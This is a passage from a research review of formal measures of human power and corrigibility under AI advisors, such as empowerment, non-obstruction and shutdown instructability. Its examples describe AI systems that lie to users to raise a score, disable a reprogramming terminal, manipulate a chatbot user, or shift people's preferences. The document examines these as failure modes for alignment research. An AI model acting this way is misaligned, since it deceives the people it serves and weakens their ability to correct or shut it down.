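The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses the goal by checking which goal the events satisfied. This works if no course of events can satisfy more than one goal. If the person gets what they want 90% of the time, the observer is right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives the least information that would allow guesses this accurate. With two equally likely goals, that minimum is 0.53 bits.

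*Directed information* counts, step by step, how much the person's actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what earlier states already revealed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues need this version because people react to what they see, so actions carry traces of past events as well as causing later ones. Revelation can't exceed it, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. Directed information in turn can't exceed empowerment, since the person's actual behaviour is one of the patterns over which empowerment takes the maximum. (They use a generous form of empowerment that covers the whole course of events and lets the person respond along the way.)

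An assistant that raises goal-attainment power therefore also raises a guaranteed minimum for revelation and for empowerment, but raising either of those gives no similar guarantee for goal-attainment power. According to the paper, a language model, Claude, carried out the derivations and wrote the code under one author's direction. The two counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

### Influence without attainment, and revelation without attainment

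A person stands in a hub with four doors and a board of seven switches, and has three steps. Each of their possible goals is to enter one of the four rooms. Under one policy, the AI system lets the switches work but blocks the doors. At each step the person can flip any of the seven switches or wait, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. They can't reach any of their possible goals, and revelation is 0.

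Under the other policy, the doors work but the switches don't. The person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter any, so there are 13 possible courses of events, or 3.70 bits. They can reach every goal with certainty, and revelation is 2 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would block the doors. Adding switches or steps would widen the gap without limit.

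The example works only if the list of goals leaves out the switches. Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could avoid drawing up a list by hand by treating every possible continuation of events as a goal. For a person who never slips, and with no discount for delay, that would give the switches about 9.2 bits and the working doors less than 5. Goal-attainment power would then favour the switches, as empowerment does. Its advantage over empowerment therefore depends on someone having judged which outcomes matter.

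The other example uses an interface with two goals. It delivers the goal the person is pursuing 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that gives no hint of the goal, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If the two outcomes are swapped, so that a person pursuing one goal gets what they would have got by pursuing the other, revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out the goal just as well. But the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 0.9 to 0. Similarly, a taxi app that took everyone bound for the station to the hospital, and vice versa, would perfectly reveal where these passengers wanted to go without taking any of them there.

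Crossing the wires doesn't change empowerment either, because it only relabels the outcomes. The drop to zero assumes that the person keeps behaving as before. Someone who noticed the crossing could ask for the opposite of what they wanted and be back at 0.9, so the damage lasts only until they learn to do this.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the scores in 1,000 randomly generated environments that were not designed to separate them. Each environment had 50 states, and in every state the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Each outcome counted as a goal, and the person took whichever action was most likely to bring about their goal. The ordering held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

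Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments. Revelation and the floor, which here ranks states exactly as goal-attainment power does, agreed in 41.8%. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated scores would agree only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The disagreements were also mostly small, since the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. However, these environments had no useless switches or crossed wires, either of which could reduce agreement to zero. Agreement also fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew, and real situations have far more of both.

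### A floor that logs can supply

Nobody can read capabilities off a record of past use, since they concern goals the person might have pursued but didn't. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another minimum for revelation, the *satisfaction floor*, from two figures that logs can supply. Let p be the share of sessions in which the user gets the goal they were pursuing, and q the share of all listed goals that an average session satisfies, intended or not. If users pursue each goal on the list equally often, then

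goal revelation ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The right-hand side measures how far the success rate is from chance. With ten goals and a system whose sessions satisfy two of them on average, q = 0.2. If users succeed in 80% of sessions, the lower bound is 1.2 bits out of a possible 3.32. If the success rate falls to 50%, the bound drops to 0.32 bits.

The floor is also 0.32 if users never succeed, because a system that reliably avoids what they want reveals what that is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that anyone monitoring the floor therefore has to check whether users are doing better or worse than chance. It would be hard to justify monitoring the floor without also monitoring p. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also insist that the figure is for monitoring only, since rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

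The floor is only as accurate as the records of what each user was trying to do. If users stop asking for the things a system does badly, the success rate rises even though they can do no more than before. The logs also don't show how much of the success was the user's own doing. A driver who would be lost without the instructions produces the same record as one who follows them but already knows the way.

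### How an advisor enters the scores

An AI system affects these scores partly through its policy. Both papers average over what the system will do in each state, so its behaviour becomes part of the environment in which the person acts. In the A/B example, the person values A and the advisor can direct either action. Suppose there is a single round, with ε = 0.9, ζ = 2 and two possible goals, doing A and doing B.

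| What the advisor does | What the person can secure if they value A | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always directs A | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Directs A or B by tossing a coin | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.72 |
| Directs whatever the person asks for | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The guaranteed value is again the same in every row, but the other scores depend on what the advisor does. If the advisor always directs people to A, somebody who wants A gets it every time, but their power is close to zero because they would get B only one time in ten if they wanted B. An advisor that complies with every request leaves the person with full power, however much they depend on it.

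Goal-attainment power also includes the loss that Oberman's figure omits when a person is indifferent between A and B. If ε reaches 1 and the advisor always directs B, the person's power falls from 1 bit to 0 because they can no longer reach A.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a partial remedy for dependence on a compliant system. Its designers could make it assume, when calculating long-term power, that at every step it has a small chance of breaking down, acting at random or even working to reduce people's power. It would then have a reason not to let people rely on it too much. This adds some of the caution of the guaranteed value, but weights the possible failures by their probability.

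The calculation takes a model of the person's behaviour as given, and an advisor that only talks enters mainly through that model. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, assume that people act partly from habit and partly by Boltzmann-rational choice, and have beliefs about what others will do. Like Oberman's model, this is a mixture, but of habit and deliberation rather than of the person's own course and the advisor's. The modelled person also expects the AI system to take the worst action it hasn't publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham don't consider this assumption realistic, but include it because it gives the system a reason to make binding commitments, which let people plan.

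Heitzig and Potham tested that version in one small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from the place they wanted to reach. The system wasn't given the goal and was trained only to raise the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. But the person was simulated, and the system could model the grid. If the model assumes real people have more skill or better information than they do, the score will overstate their power. Heitzig and Potham worry about this kind of "wishful thinking".

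### False beliefs that raise the score

Because the model includes a person's beliefs, a system can raise their score by changing what they believe, even if the new beliefs are false. Heitzig and Potham admit in both of their papers that such a system might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if correct beliefs would make goals harder to reach.

Suppose two neighbours can share the cost of a well, and each will pay only if they expect the other to. Neither expects it, so the well isn't built. An advisor then gets it built by falsely telling each neighbour that the other has agreed. Having water makes many other goals easier to reach, so both neighbours' scores go up.

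Heitzig and Potham doubt that this is clearly undesirable, since the system would do it only when it increased people's power overall. They also propose a fix, which is to penalize the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and how others really behave. The penalty would cover the lie about the neighbour but not a lie about the price of the well. An advisor acts only through what it tells people, so it is risky to have it maximize any score that can reward false beliefs, even if deception might be a marginal problem for a system that acts on the world in many ways. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their three quantities is a safe objective on its own.

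### Power taken from bystanders

A score for one person also leaves out everyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant helping a user on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, while a bystander acted independently. They trained the assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment over three steps, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random.

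The bystander was worse off in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. When the assistant was trained to infer the user's goal and help with that instead, the range was 49% to 96%. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Other assistants stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach, or left the bystander stuck in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

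These percentages count even small drops, and an assistant that acts at random isn't the same as no assistant. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective increased that empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less with the combined objective.

Heitzig and Potham designed their total for a whole population with this conflict in mind. It gives so much weight to people with little power that if one person loses their last bit, no gain to one other person who also started with one bit can make up for it. Oberman's model contains only one person, so it can't represent harm to others. An advisor can cause such harm just by talking to its user. For example, a navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street gets them home sooner but makes the street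 harder for residents to cross.

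## Power as whether the person's values and corrections make a difference

In the A/B example, an advisor that always recommends A and one that recommends whatever the person values give the same recommendation while the person values A. They would differ only if the person came to value B. Several researchers have based measures of control on this difference, comparing what happens with what would have happened if the person had wanted, chosen or instructed something else.

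### Acting on one's values

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AI systems whose only goal is to help the people they serve to guide and correct them. Researchers call this openness to correction *corrigibility*. One of the proposed training methods would reward a system according to a formal measure of corrigibility, and Max Harms had published a candidate in 2024. At its centre is a definition of the person's power:

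power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)], where

- v ~ Q and v′ ~ Q;
- a ~ P(a | x, v) and d ~ P(d | x, v′, a);
- a′ ~ P(a′ | x, v′) and d′ ~ P(d′ | x, v′, a′).

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". Here x is the person's surroundings, including the AI's behaviour, a is an action, and d is an outcome. The two sets of values, v and v′, are drawn from a fixed distribution Q, which favours simple ones. In the term before the minus sign, the person has the values v′ but acts as somebody with the values v would. In the term after it, they still have the values v′ and act on them. Both outcomes are scored by v, so power is how much better the outcome is, by the standard of v, when the person acts on v instead of v′, while everything else that might reveal their values stays the same.

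Harms gives the example of Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite dish 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. Her meals are worth 44.5 on average. If she ordered according to random values, each dish would arrive equally often and the average would be 13.3. Her power, for these particular values, is the difference between these averages, about 31. If her servants never made a mistake, her power would be about 57.

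Now suppose an AI makes Alice order pizza regardless of her values. Her meals are worth 80, which is more than faultless servants could achieve, because she no longer orders the wrong dish by accident. But her order is the same under every set of values, so the two terms are equal and her power is 0. Her power is also 0 if the servants infer her favourite dish from her body language and bring it regardless of what she orders.

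Many people would be happy with the servants who read body language, and such servants get the highest possible score on goal-attainment power. The table compares the two scores for a person who follows advice with probability 0.9 and is equally likely to value only A or only B.

| What the advisor directs | Goal-attainment power (at most 1 bit) | Harms's power (at most 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
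| Always A | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Whatever the person asks for | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whatever it infers the person wants, regardless of what they ask for | 1 | 0.05 |

The low score in the last row makes more sense when the advisor's inference can be wrong, because a person would normally correct the mistake by asking for something else, and this advisor ignores such requests. The score does seem harsh for an advisor that infers correctly.

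### A minus sign that rewards ruin

Harms warned from the start that the formula was incomplete. It gives the AI no reason to warn people about consequences they haven't foreseen, and no guidance on what to do if the person has died. It also offers no protection if the AI's beliefs about the world are wrong. In 2025 he reported a much worse flaw, which came from subtracting a term that depends on human values.

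For example, say there are three possible outcomes, A, B and ruin, and ruin is worth 0 to everybody. Half of all people value A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the other half value them the other way round. With an obedient AI, and judged by v, acting on v is worth 1 and acting on v′ is worth 0.75 on average, because v and v′ agree half of the time. Power is the difference between these two values, which is 0.25.

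A different AI can tell what the person really values. It brings about ruin whenever the person's order matches those values, and otherwise obeys. When v and v′ agree, both terms are 0. When they differ, a person with the values v′ who acts on v gives an order that doesn't match, so the AI obeys and the result is worth 1. Acting on v′ brings ruin, worth 0. Power is 0.5, twice as much as with the obedient AI. But real people generally order what they value, so the mismatched orders that produce this score hardly ever occur, and the AI brings ruin to nearly everybody.

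A person can score high on the formula while getting nothing they want, so it fails as a measurement as well as a training target. Harms considered dropping the subtracted term, but an AI might then accumulate power on behalf of typical human values whenever an instruction was ambiguous, so he recommended keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. The formula's failure does not refute his underlying idea that power requires actions to depend on values and outcomes to depend on actions.

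### Room to change the advisor

A person can also keep control by changing the advisor itself. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, Alex Turner, who led the work on POWER, measures how much room they have to do so:

policy-modification corrigibility = max over distributions of the person's policy of I(person's policy now; AI's policy at time n).

He adapted this measure from empowerment, replacing the later state of the world with the AI's later policy. In each round the person and the AI both act, and the environment determines what happens next and whether either party's policy changes. If a navigation app has three on/off switches, for motorways, tolls and ferries, its user can give it any of eight policies, so the measure is 3 bits. If the app ignores the switches, the measure is 0. If the user can set only one switch a day, it is 1 bit after one day and 3 bits after three.

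Turner gives the example of a room with blue walls, an AI that paints them, and a terminal through which a person can reprogram the AI. An AI that immediately disables the terminal has minimal corrigibility. So does one that always forces a colour, because this also overrides any attempt to reprogram it.

The measure scores a person's influence over the AI's policy rather than its individual actions. An AI with a fixed policy of copying the person's every move would score zero, and so would an advisor that always obeyed requests but could never be reprogrammed, although that advisor would earn the highest score on Harms's formula. Its user gets what they ask for but can't change how it handles questions they haven't thought to ask.

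Counting policies has the same problem as counting states. An app with a thousand colour schemes gains about 10 bits that have nothing to do with its advice. One reader of Turner's proposal imagined a situation with 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. Free choice among the bad policies would score 166 bits, compared with 100 for the good ones. Another reader pointed out that the measure takes the maximum over everything the person could do, including things nobody would do. So an AI that accepted corrections only from people who first entered a torture chamber could still score highly.

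Turner agrees that the measure would be unsafe as a target for a capable AI. He presents it as capturing one part of corrigibility, and it helps him distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Suppose somebody asks an AI which shoes to buy. If they end up with red shoes when they like red and blue shoes when they like blue, the AI may have persuaded them, but the choice still depended on their tastes. Turner would call it manipulation if they end up with red shoes whatever they like. Similarly, an AI that led every user to install the same new policy would have a corrigibility of 0, however freely each of them seemed to choose.

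### With the advisor on and with it off

Turner also proposed a test that leaves out how the AI works and looks only at whether it gets in the way. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if, for every goal g in the set,

value of g with the AI on, if the person pursues g ≥ value of g with the AI off, if the person pursues g.

In his smallest example, a person alone can choose between two outcomes. When the AI is on, it chooses instead, from those two and a third. Whichever outcome the AI's policy selects, the policy obstructs somebody who could have had something better with the AI off. In the A/B example with ε = 0.9, an advisor that always directs A does not obstruct somebody who wants A, but it obstructs anybody who wants B, because their chance of getting B falls from 1 to 0.1. An advisor that directs whatever the person asks for obstructs neither.

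The test needs no distribution over goals and doesn't count them, so near-duplicate goals can't distort it. But someone still has to choose which goals to include. Turner notes that any AI obstructs the goal of never turning on an AI, and that designers might want an AI to obstruct people who wish to commit torture.

The result depends heavily on what "off" means, because life without the advisor is the baseline. Suppose a driver could once reach the station 90% of the time without help. After a year of using a navigation app, they reach it 60% of the time with the app and would manage only 30% without it. The app doubles their chances compared with switching it off today, but reduces them by a third compared with never having installed it. Turner's definition concerns the decision to activate an AI, so the second comparison fits it better. A developer who tested the app by withdrawing it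 from long-standing users for a day would be making the first comparison, and would conclude that the app helps.

Events unrelated to the advisor can also change the fallback. Turner concedes that a lethal AI counts as non-obstructive if another AI would soon have killed everybody anyway. A benign AI that set off a disaster through a freak chain of events would count as obstructive. He accepts both results because the test measures an AI's actual effect on people's prospects, not its intentions or what it could foresee.

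### A request to stop

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, narrow the question to a single correction, the request to shut down. In their model the AI acts, the person either asks it to stop or doesn't, the AI acts again, and it then either shuts down or carries on. The person's utility U can be any number, with 0 as the neutral level. An AI is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

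- Obedience: if the person asks it to stop, it stops with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the AI's behaviour leaves the person in a position where they ask it to stop whenever, given what they can observe, carrying on has a lower expected utility than stopping.
- Caution: the expected utility of shutting it down is at least 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that such an AI never leaves the person with negative expected utility. Their proof divides the possible cases by what the person observes. When carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop, and an obedient AI does. In every other case, the expected result is at least as good as stopping. The average over all cases is therefore at least the expected utility of shutting down, which is at least 0 because the AI is cautious.

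Obedience is very easy for an advisor that acts only through messages, because the person can close the app. The other two conditions, vigilance and caution, are much harder to meet. A driver who stopped checking the assistant's directions because they were usually right is no longer well placed to notice when they go wrong, which weakens vigilance. Caution addresses dependence. If a driver can no longer find the way alone, switching off the app might be worth −1 and keeping a bad app −0.5. The driver is perfectly vigilant in keeping the app on, since switching it off would be worse, and the app obeys every request it receives. The app fails only on caution, which captures the driver's loss even though the driver can still switch the app off.

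Vigilance depends on what the person can see, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose stopping is worth 0, and an assistant's advice is worth 0.5 on 70% of days and −1 on the other 30%. A user who can tell the days apart asks it to stop on the bad ones and averages 0.35. A user who can't tell them apart expects 0.05 every day, which is better than stopping, so they count as vigilant even if they never ask it to stop. The theorem covers both users, although only the first avoids any harm.

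Carey and Everitt also connect these conditions with Turner's test. They consider changes to the person's utility, each with a matching change in when the person asks the AI to stop. They prove that an AI does at least as well as shutdown after every such change that preserves vigilance if, and only if, it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Their version of non-obstruction doesn't require caution because it compares the AI with a shutdown that happens after the AI has already acted, by which time the AI may have made the fallback worse.

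The theorem also explains why doing what people want isn't enough. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out whether they really enjoy talking to it, and then does the opposite of what the manipulated user requests. It shuts down whenever it should. But a user who only wanted the chatbot to obey would get −1, compared with 0 from a shutdown. The chatbot got the right result only because it had guessed the user's values correctly, and it is no use to someone whose values have changed to ones it doesn't serve.

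Nobody can yet check the conditions directly, because vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility, which developers don't know. If they did, they could build an AI to maximize it. Some existing methods aim to remove the AI's incentive to influence the request. Carey and Everitt show that these methods give the full guarantee only if we also assume that an AI with no such incentive leaves the person vigilant. One reason to doubt that assumption is that Armstrong and O'Rourke's profit forecasts changed profits even though the forecaster gained nothing by changing them.

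### What voters want and how they vote

Political scientists encountered a version of this problem when studying committees, where members influence one another before they vote. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes the standard Banzhaf index as a measure of how often a voter is decisive, with every coalition weighted equally. But a member who always votes as a colleague suggests can cast the decisive vote even though their own preference has no effect on the result. In 1982, Hoede and Bakker proposed an index that starts from each member's *inclination*, meaning how they would vote if nobody influenced them. Rusinowska and De Swart (2007) write that this index accounts for the members' preferences and the social structure in which they influence each other.

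In its generalized form, a voter's index is

probability that the group decides yes if the voter is inclined to yes − probability that it decides yes if the voter is inclined to no,

with every combination of inclinations equally likely. Take a committee of three that decides by majority, in which the person sometimes follows a colleague's advice and nobody else influences anybody.

| | Person never follows the colleague | Follows 90% of the time | Always follows |
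| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Colleague | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Third member | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |

With no influence, each member's inclination decides the result whenever the other two disagree, which is half the time and matches the Banzhaf index. If the person always follows the colleague, the two form a majority and the colleague decides every result, although the person's vote is still needed whenever the colleague and the third member disagree. The third member, who takes no advice, loses as much power as the person.

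When the person decides alone, the index equals the rise in the probability of B if the person comes to value B, as in the A/B example. Because the index depends only on the final decision, it can't distinguish somebody who ignores all advice from somebody who depends entirely on a compliant advisor. Later researchers therefore defined separate influence indices for the same voting model, which measure how often a group gets a voter who was inclined to vote against it to vote with it instead. With a single advisor, this frequency is the influence coefficient.

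### When advice changes what the person wants

A person's inclination is supposed to be what they would do without influence, but a year of conversations with an advisor can change the inclination itself. It is then unclear whose values the measures should use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to study *preference drift*. In their model, the state of the world and the person's way of evaluating it both change over time, and the AI's actions can affect both. They say an AI influences a person's preferences if it makes any difference to how those preferences are likely to develop, compared with an AI that does nothing.

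In their main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates each exposure at −100, but he would rate it at +100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings at each moment loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and is ahead from the third, so it converts him if it plans over three or more steps. Bob would now want the AI never to show him such material, but after converting he would want it to do so every time.

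Deferring to the original Bob can also lead to bad outcomes. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, though he later rates that life at −10 per step. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his preferences, serving those preferences means keeping him one.

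Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose evaluation should count.

| Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| The person's at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| The person's at the start | It can lock people into their old preferences, and makes the poet miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | It still makes the poet miserable, and can't help people improve on their natural course |
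| The person's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't change how preferences develop | In most of the examples, the AI may only do nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | The AI feeds people clickbait that they later resent |
| Those of one privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version the AI could bring about, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | For Bob, the AI may only do nothing |

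The rule in the last row closely resembles Turner's non-obstruction, since both compare the AI with inaction for every goal in a set. But Turner assumes the person pursues the same goal throughout, while Carroll and colleagues let the person change and require every version of the person to approve of the same course of events. When the versions are as opposed as the two Bobs, only inaction satisfies the rule.

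They conclude that designers must choose between building an AI that hardly ever acts and making a contestable judgment about which influences are legitimate. Designers can't make that judgment from mathematics alone. If the example replaced the conspiracy theories with therapy that a patient dreads beforehand and values afterwards, the numbers could be the same, but most people would side with the later self.

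### Which measures register the drift

Suppose a person who valued A comes to value B through conversation with an advisor, and from then on always does B without prompting. They have full control by the Hoede–Bakker index, because they do what they are inclined to do. Their empowerment and goal-attainment power don't change, provided they could still do A if they wanted to. The guaranteed value for each utility also stays the same, so none of these measures detects that the person has moved from one utility to another. The advisor's influence is the kind of power Lukes described, in which the people subject to it have no complaint.

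Policy-modification corrigibility detects drift only if the drift narrows the range of things the person might do to the AI. If users become fond of an advisor but could still reprogram it in as many ways as before, the score doesn't change.

Shutdown instructability can miss the manipulation of a user's preferences, depending on which utility function the definition uses. A user who has been talked into loving a chatbot no longer asks it to stop. They may no longer be vigilant by their original utility function, in which case the chatbot fails, but they are still as vigilant as before by their new one. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition permits an AI to manipulate people's preferences if it does enough good to compensate, for example by curing cancer while talking people into giving it more computing power.

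Non-obstruction can detect the change if the test keeps using the person's original goal. Someone who sets out to do A but is talked into B gets less of A than they would have without the advisor, so the advisor obstructed them. But the would-be poet gets more of what he originally wanted with the AI's help, so the AI passes the same test even though he ends up hating his life.

Harms's formula for power doesn't detect drift in a person's values because it uses a fixed distribution of values. He fixed the distribution because an AI could otherwise raise the score by making people's values more random. To discourage brainwashing, he multiplied the AI's contribution to the person's power by a factor that measures how similar the person's likely values are to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. One version of this factor is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,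 a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the person would have had a 90% chance of still valuing A next year, and the advisor reduces this to 10%, the factor is 0.17. If the advisor reduces it only to 80%, the factor is 0.96.

The factor counts all drift, whether or not the person welcomes it. Harms recognized that it would penalize an AI for discussing the history of philosophy with someone who wanted to learn, and might lead the AI to make them forget what they had learned. It would also discourage the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others, because an inactive AI wouldn't have protected them. And if people would have replaced an inactive AI with one that changed their values, the real AI would have a reason to make the same change itself.

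A reader of Harms's work suggested that each instruction should permit the AI a normal amount of influence over the user, so that a request for philosophy lessons would let it change the user's mind about as much as such lessons usually do. Harms thought something like this might work, but worried that an AI might use all of its permitted influence to fulfil a deal with a propagandist who pays AIs to instil particular values in their users.

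## The fallback: what a person does when not following advice

To say how far advice has changed a person's behaviour, we need to know what they would have done without it. Oberman's model contains three different answers: what the person does alone, what their best plan is, and what they do in the rounds when they don't follow the advisor. These are easy to confuse because all three are A in the A/B example.

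### Habit, best plan and fallback

Suppose a driver can take the river road to work, worth 1 on any day, or the ring road, worth 0.6. They know both roads but always take the ring road out of habit. An app can direct them along either road or down a quarry track worth 0. Let ε = 0.3.

The driver would take the ring road if they had no advisor, so that is their *default policy*. Oberman measures the advisor's deviation from this policy. The app can move the driver off the ring road on 30% of days by directing them to another route, so its deviation is 0.3.

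The driver's *best unaided plan* is to take the river road, which would earn them 1 a day. The person's loss is measured from this plan. An observer could learn the default by watching the driver before they install the app, but would need to know the driver's utility to work out the best plan.

The *fallback* is what the driver does on the 70% of days when they don't follow the app. Oberman proves his main theorem only for a message-independent fallback, meaning that the driver's choice on those days can depend on where they are and on where they ended up when they followed the app, but not on the directions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a driver who infers a traffic jam from the directions, or one who does the opposite of what the app recommends.

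Many fallbacks meet this condition, and the guaranteed value is calculated from the best one. Here that means taking the river road on every day the driver chooses the route, so the guarantee is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 a day. With a hostile app, this driver would get only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 a day, because they would keep to the ring road on those days. The driver could secure 0.7, but that figure is a poor forecast of what they will get.

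### When the fallback is weak

If the driver had never learned the river road, the best they could do alone would be 0.6 and their guarantee would be 0.42. Inability lowers the guarantee even for someone who never follows advice, while habit does not change it.

The next table shows four drivers who want to reach the station each day. Arriving is worth 1 and not arriving is worth 0. The worst message always sends them somewhere else.

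| Driver | Chance of arriving alone | ε | Chance they can guarantee | Loss compared with driving alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the way, ignores the app | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Barely knows the way, ignores the app | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Knows the way, follows the app two days in three | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Barely knows the way, follows the app two days in three | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

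The driver who barely knows the way and ignores the app can guarantee exactly as much as the skilled driver who relies on it. But the app has no influence over the unskilled driver, who needs lessons to do better, while the skilled driver could rely on it less and recover everything they lost. To tell whether an advisor has taken control, one therefore has to compare a person's guarantee with what the same person could do alone, because a low guarantee by itself isn't evidence of it.

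The loss figure can mislead in the opposite direction. Of the two drivers who rely on the app, the unskilled one has the smaller loss because they had less to lose. Someone who monitored only the loss would conclude that reliance is safest among people who can't manage without the app.

That conclusion is correct in one respect. If the app is always right, the unskilled driver's chance of arriving rises from 0.3 to 0.77, while the skilled driver's rises only from 0.9 to 0.97. Following the app improves the unskilled driver's chance as long as the app is right more than 30% of the time, but it improves the skilled driver's only if the app is right more than 90% of the time. People with weak fallbacks have the most reason to rely on advice, but they are also the least able to secure a good outcome if the advice turns bad.

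### One round at a time

These examples start afresh each day. When today's choice affects tomorrow's, the guarantee has to include the future, and a recursion does this one round at a time. Write W(x) for the guaranteed value in state x, with the utility and ε fixed. With probability 1 − ε the person takes an action of their own, receives its payoff and moves to a new state. With probability ε the same happens with whatever the message directs. An own action a and a message m therefore give the person

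(1 − ε) × [payoff of a + γ × expected W after a] + ε × [payoff of following m + γ × expected W after m].

The part before the plus sign in the middle depends only on the person's choice, and the part after it only on the advisor's. The best own action is the same whatever the message is, and the worst message is the same whatever the person intends. So

W(x) = (1 − ε) × max over own actions of [payoff + γ × expected W next] + ε × min over messages of [payoff + γ × expected W next].

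One can solve this equation by setting W to 0 everywhere, calculating the right-hand side, and repeatedly feeding the result back in. In the A/B example with ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the successive values are 0.7, 1.33, 1.90, and so on, converging to 7. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution.

The recursion is older than the question about advisors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) studies robots that carry out their chosen action with probability 1 − α and an adversary's action with probability α, such as when they are suddenly pushed. It shows that the value splits into a best-action part and a worst-action part. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) writes out the same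 recursion for tasks with a fixed number of rounds. One of its examples is medical advice, but the roles are reversed. The policy is the advice, and the disturbance is a patient who refuses the drug, forgets it or takes too much.

In both of those models, the adversary chooses from the same actions as the agent, whereas messages in Oberman's model can also lead to places the person could not reach alone. The split doesn't depend on this difference. His model belongs to a wider class of games in which the two players' contributions to the payoffs and to the transitions add up. Dutta and Das (2022), in *More on homotopy continuation method and discounted zero-sum stochastic game*, restate a known result that both players in such games have optimal strategies that choose one action in each state, without randomizing or depending on the past.

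The recursion also shows that the best fallback can differ from the best unaided plan. Suppose somebody chooses between a job across a mountain pass, worth 1 a day, and a job along a valley road, worth 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the jobs are worth 10 and 8 in total to a person driving without advice, so the best unaided plan is to cross the pass. Now let ε = 0.1. The worst message on the pass sends the car over the edge, making everything from then on worth 0, while in the valley the person loses one day's payoff.

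- Pass: W = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9W), so W = 4.7.
- Valley: W = 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.9W) + 0.1 × 0.9W, so W = 7.2.

Someone who may follow bad advice one day in ten can secure more by taking the worse job than by sticking to the plan that was best when they acted alone, which secures 4.7. Oberman's upper bound on the loss assumes that they stick to that plan, which is another reason the true loss can be well below the bound.

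### A person who reads the messages

Real people read the advice they decide not to follow. In a supplementary remark, Oberman considers a person whose fallback may use every message received so far. This person can always ignore the messages, so their guarantee is at least as high as it would be with a fallback that doesn't use them. Under the echo condition, their guarantee is also no higher than what they could earn alone. The guarantees with and without messages in the fallback are equal at ε = 0, where messages have no effect, and at ε = 1, where the person's own choice never takes effect.

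Oberman lists it as an open question whether the guarantee for a person who reads the messages falls steadily between those two points. His proof for the message-independent case relies on a more influential advisor imitating a less influential one. A person who reads the messages would see different ones from the imitator than from the advisor being imitated, and might act differently, so the imitation could fail.

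The recursion appears to settle the question. The following argument isn't in Oberman's paper, but it uses only his definitions with ε fixed.

1. Let the advisor always send the message that attains the minimum in the recursion for the current state.
2. The message is then a fixed function of the state. The person already sees the state, so reading the message tells them nothing new.
3. The person now faces an ordinary decision problem with no opponent. The best total they can earn satisfies the recursion with the minimum already filled in. W satisfies the same equation, and the equation has only one solution, so the best total is W.
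4. A reading person therefore can't guarantee more than W. They can guarantee at least W by ignoring the messages, so their guarantee is exactly W.

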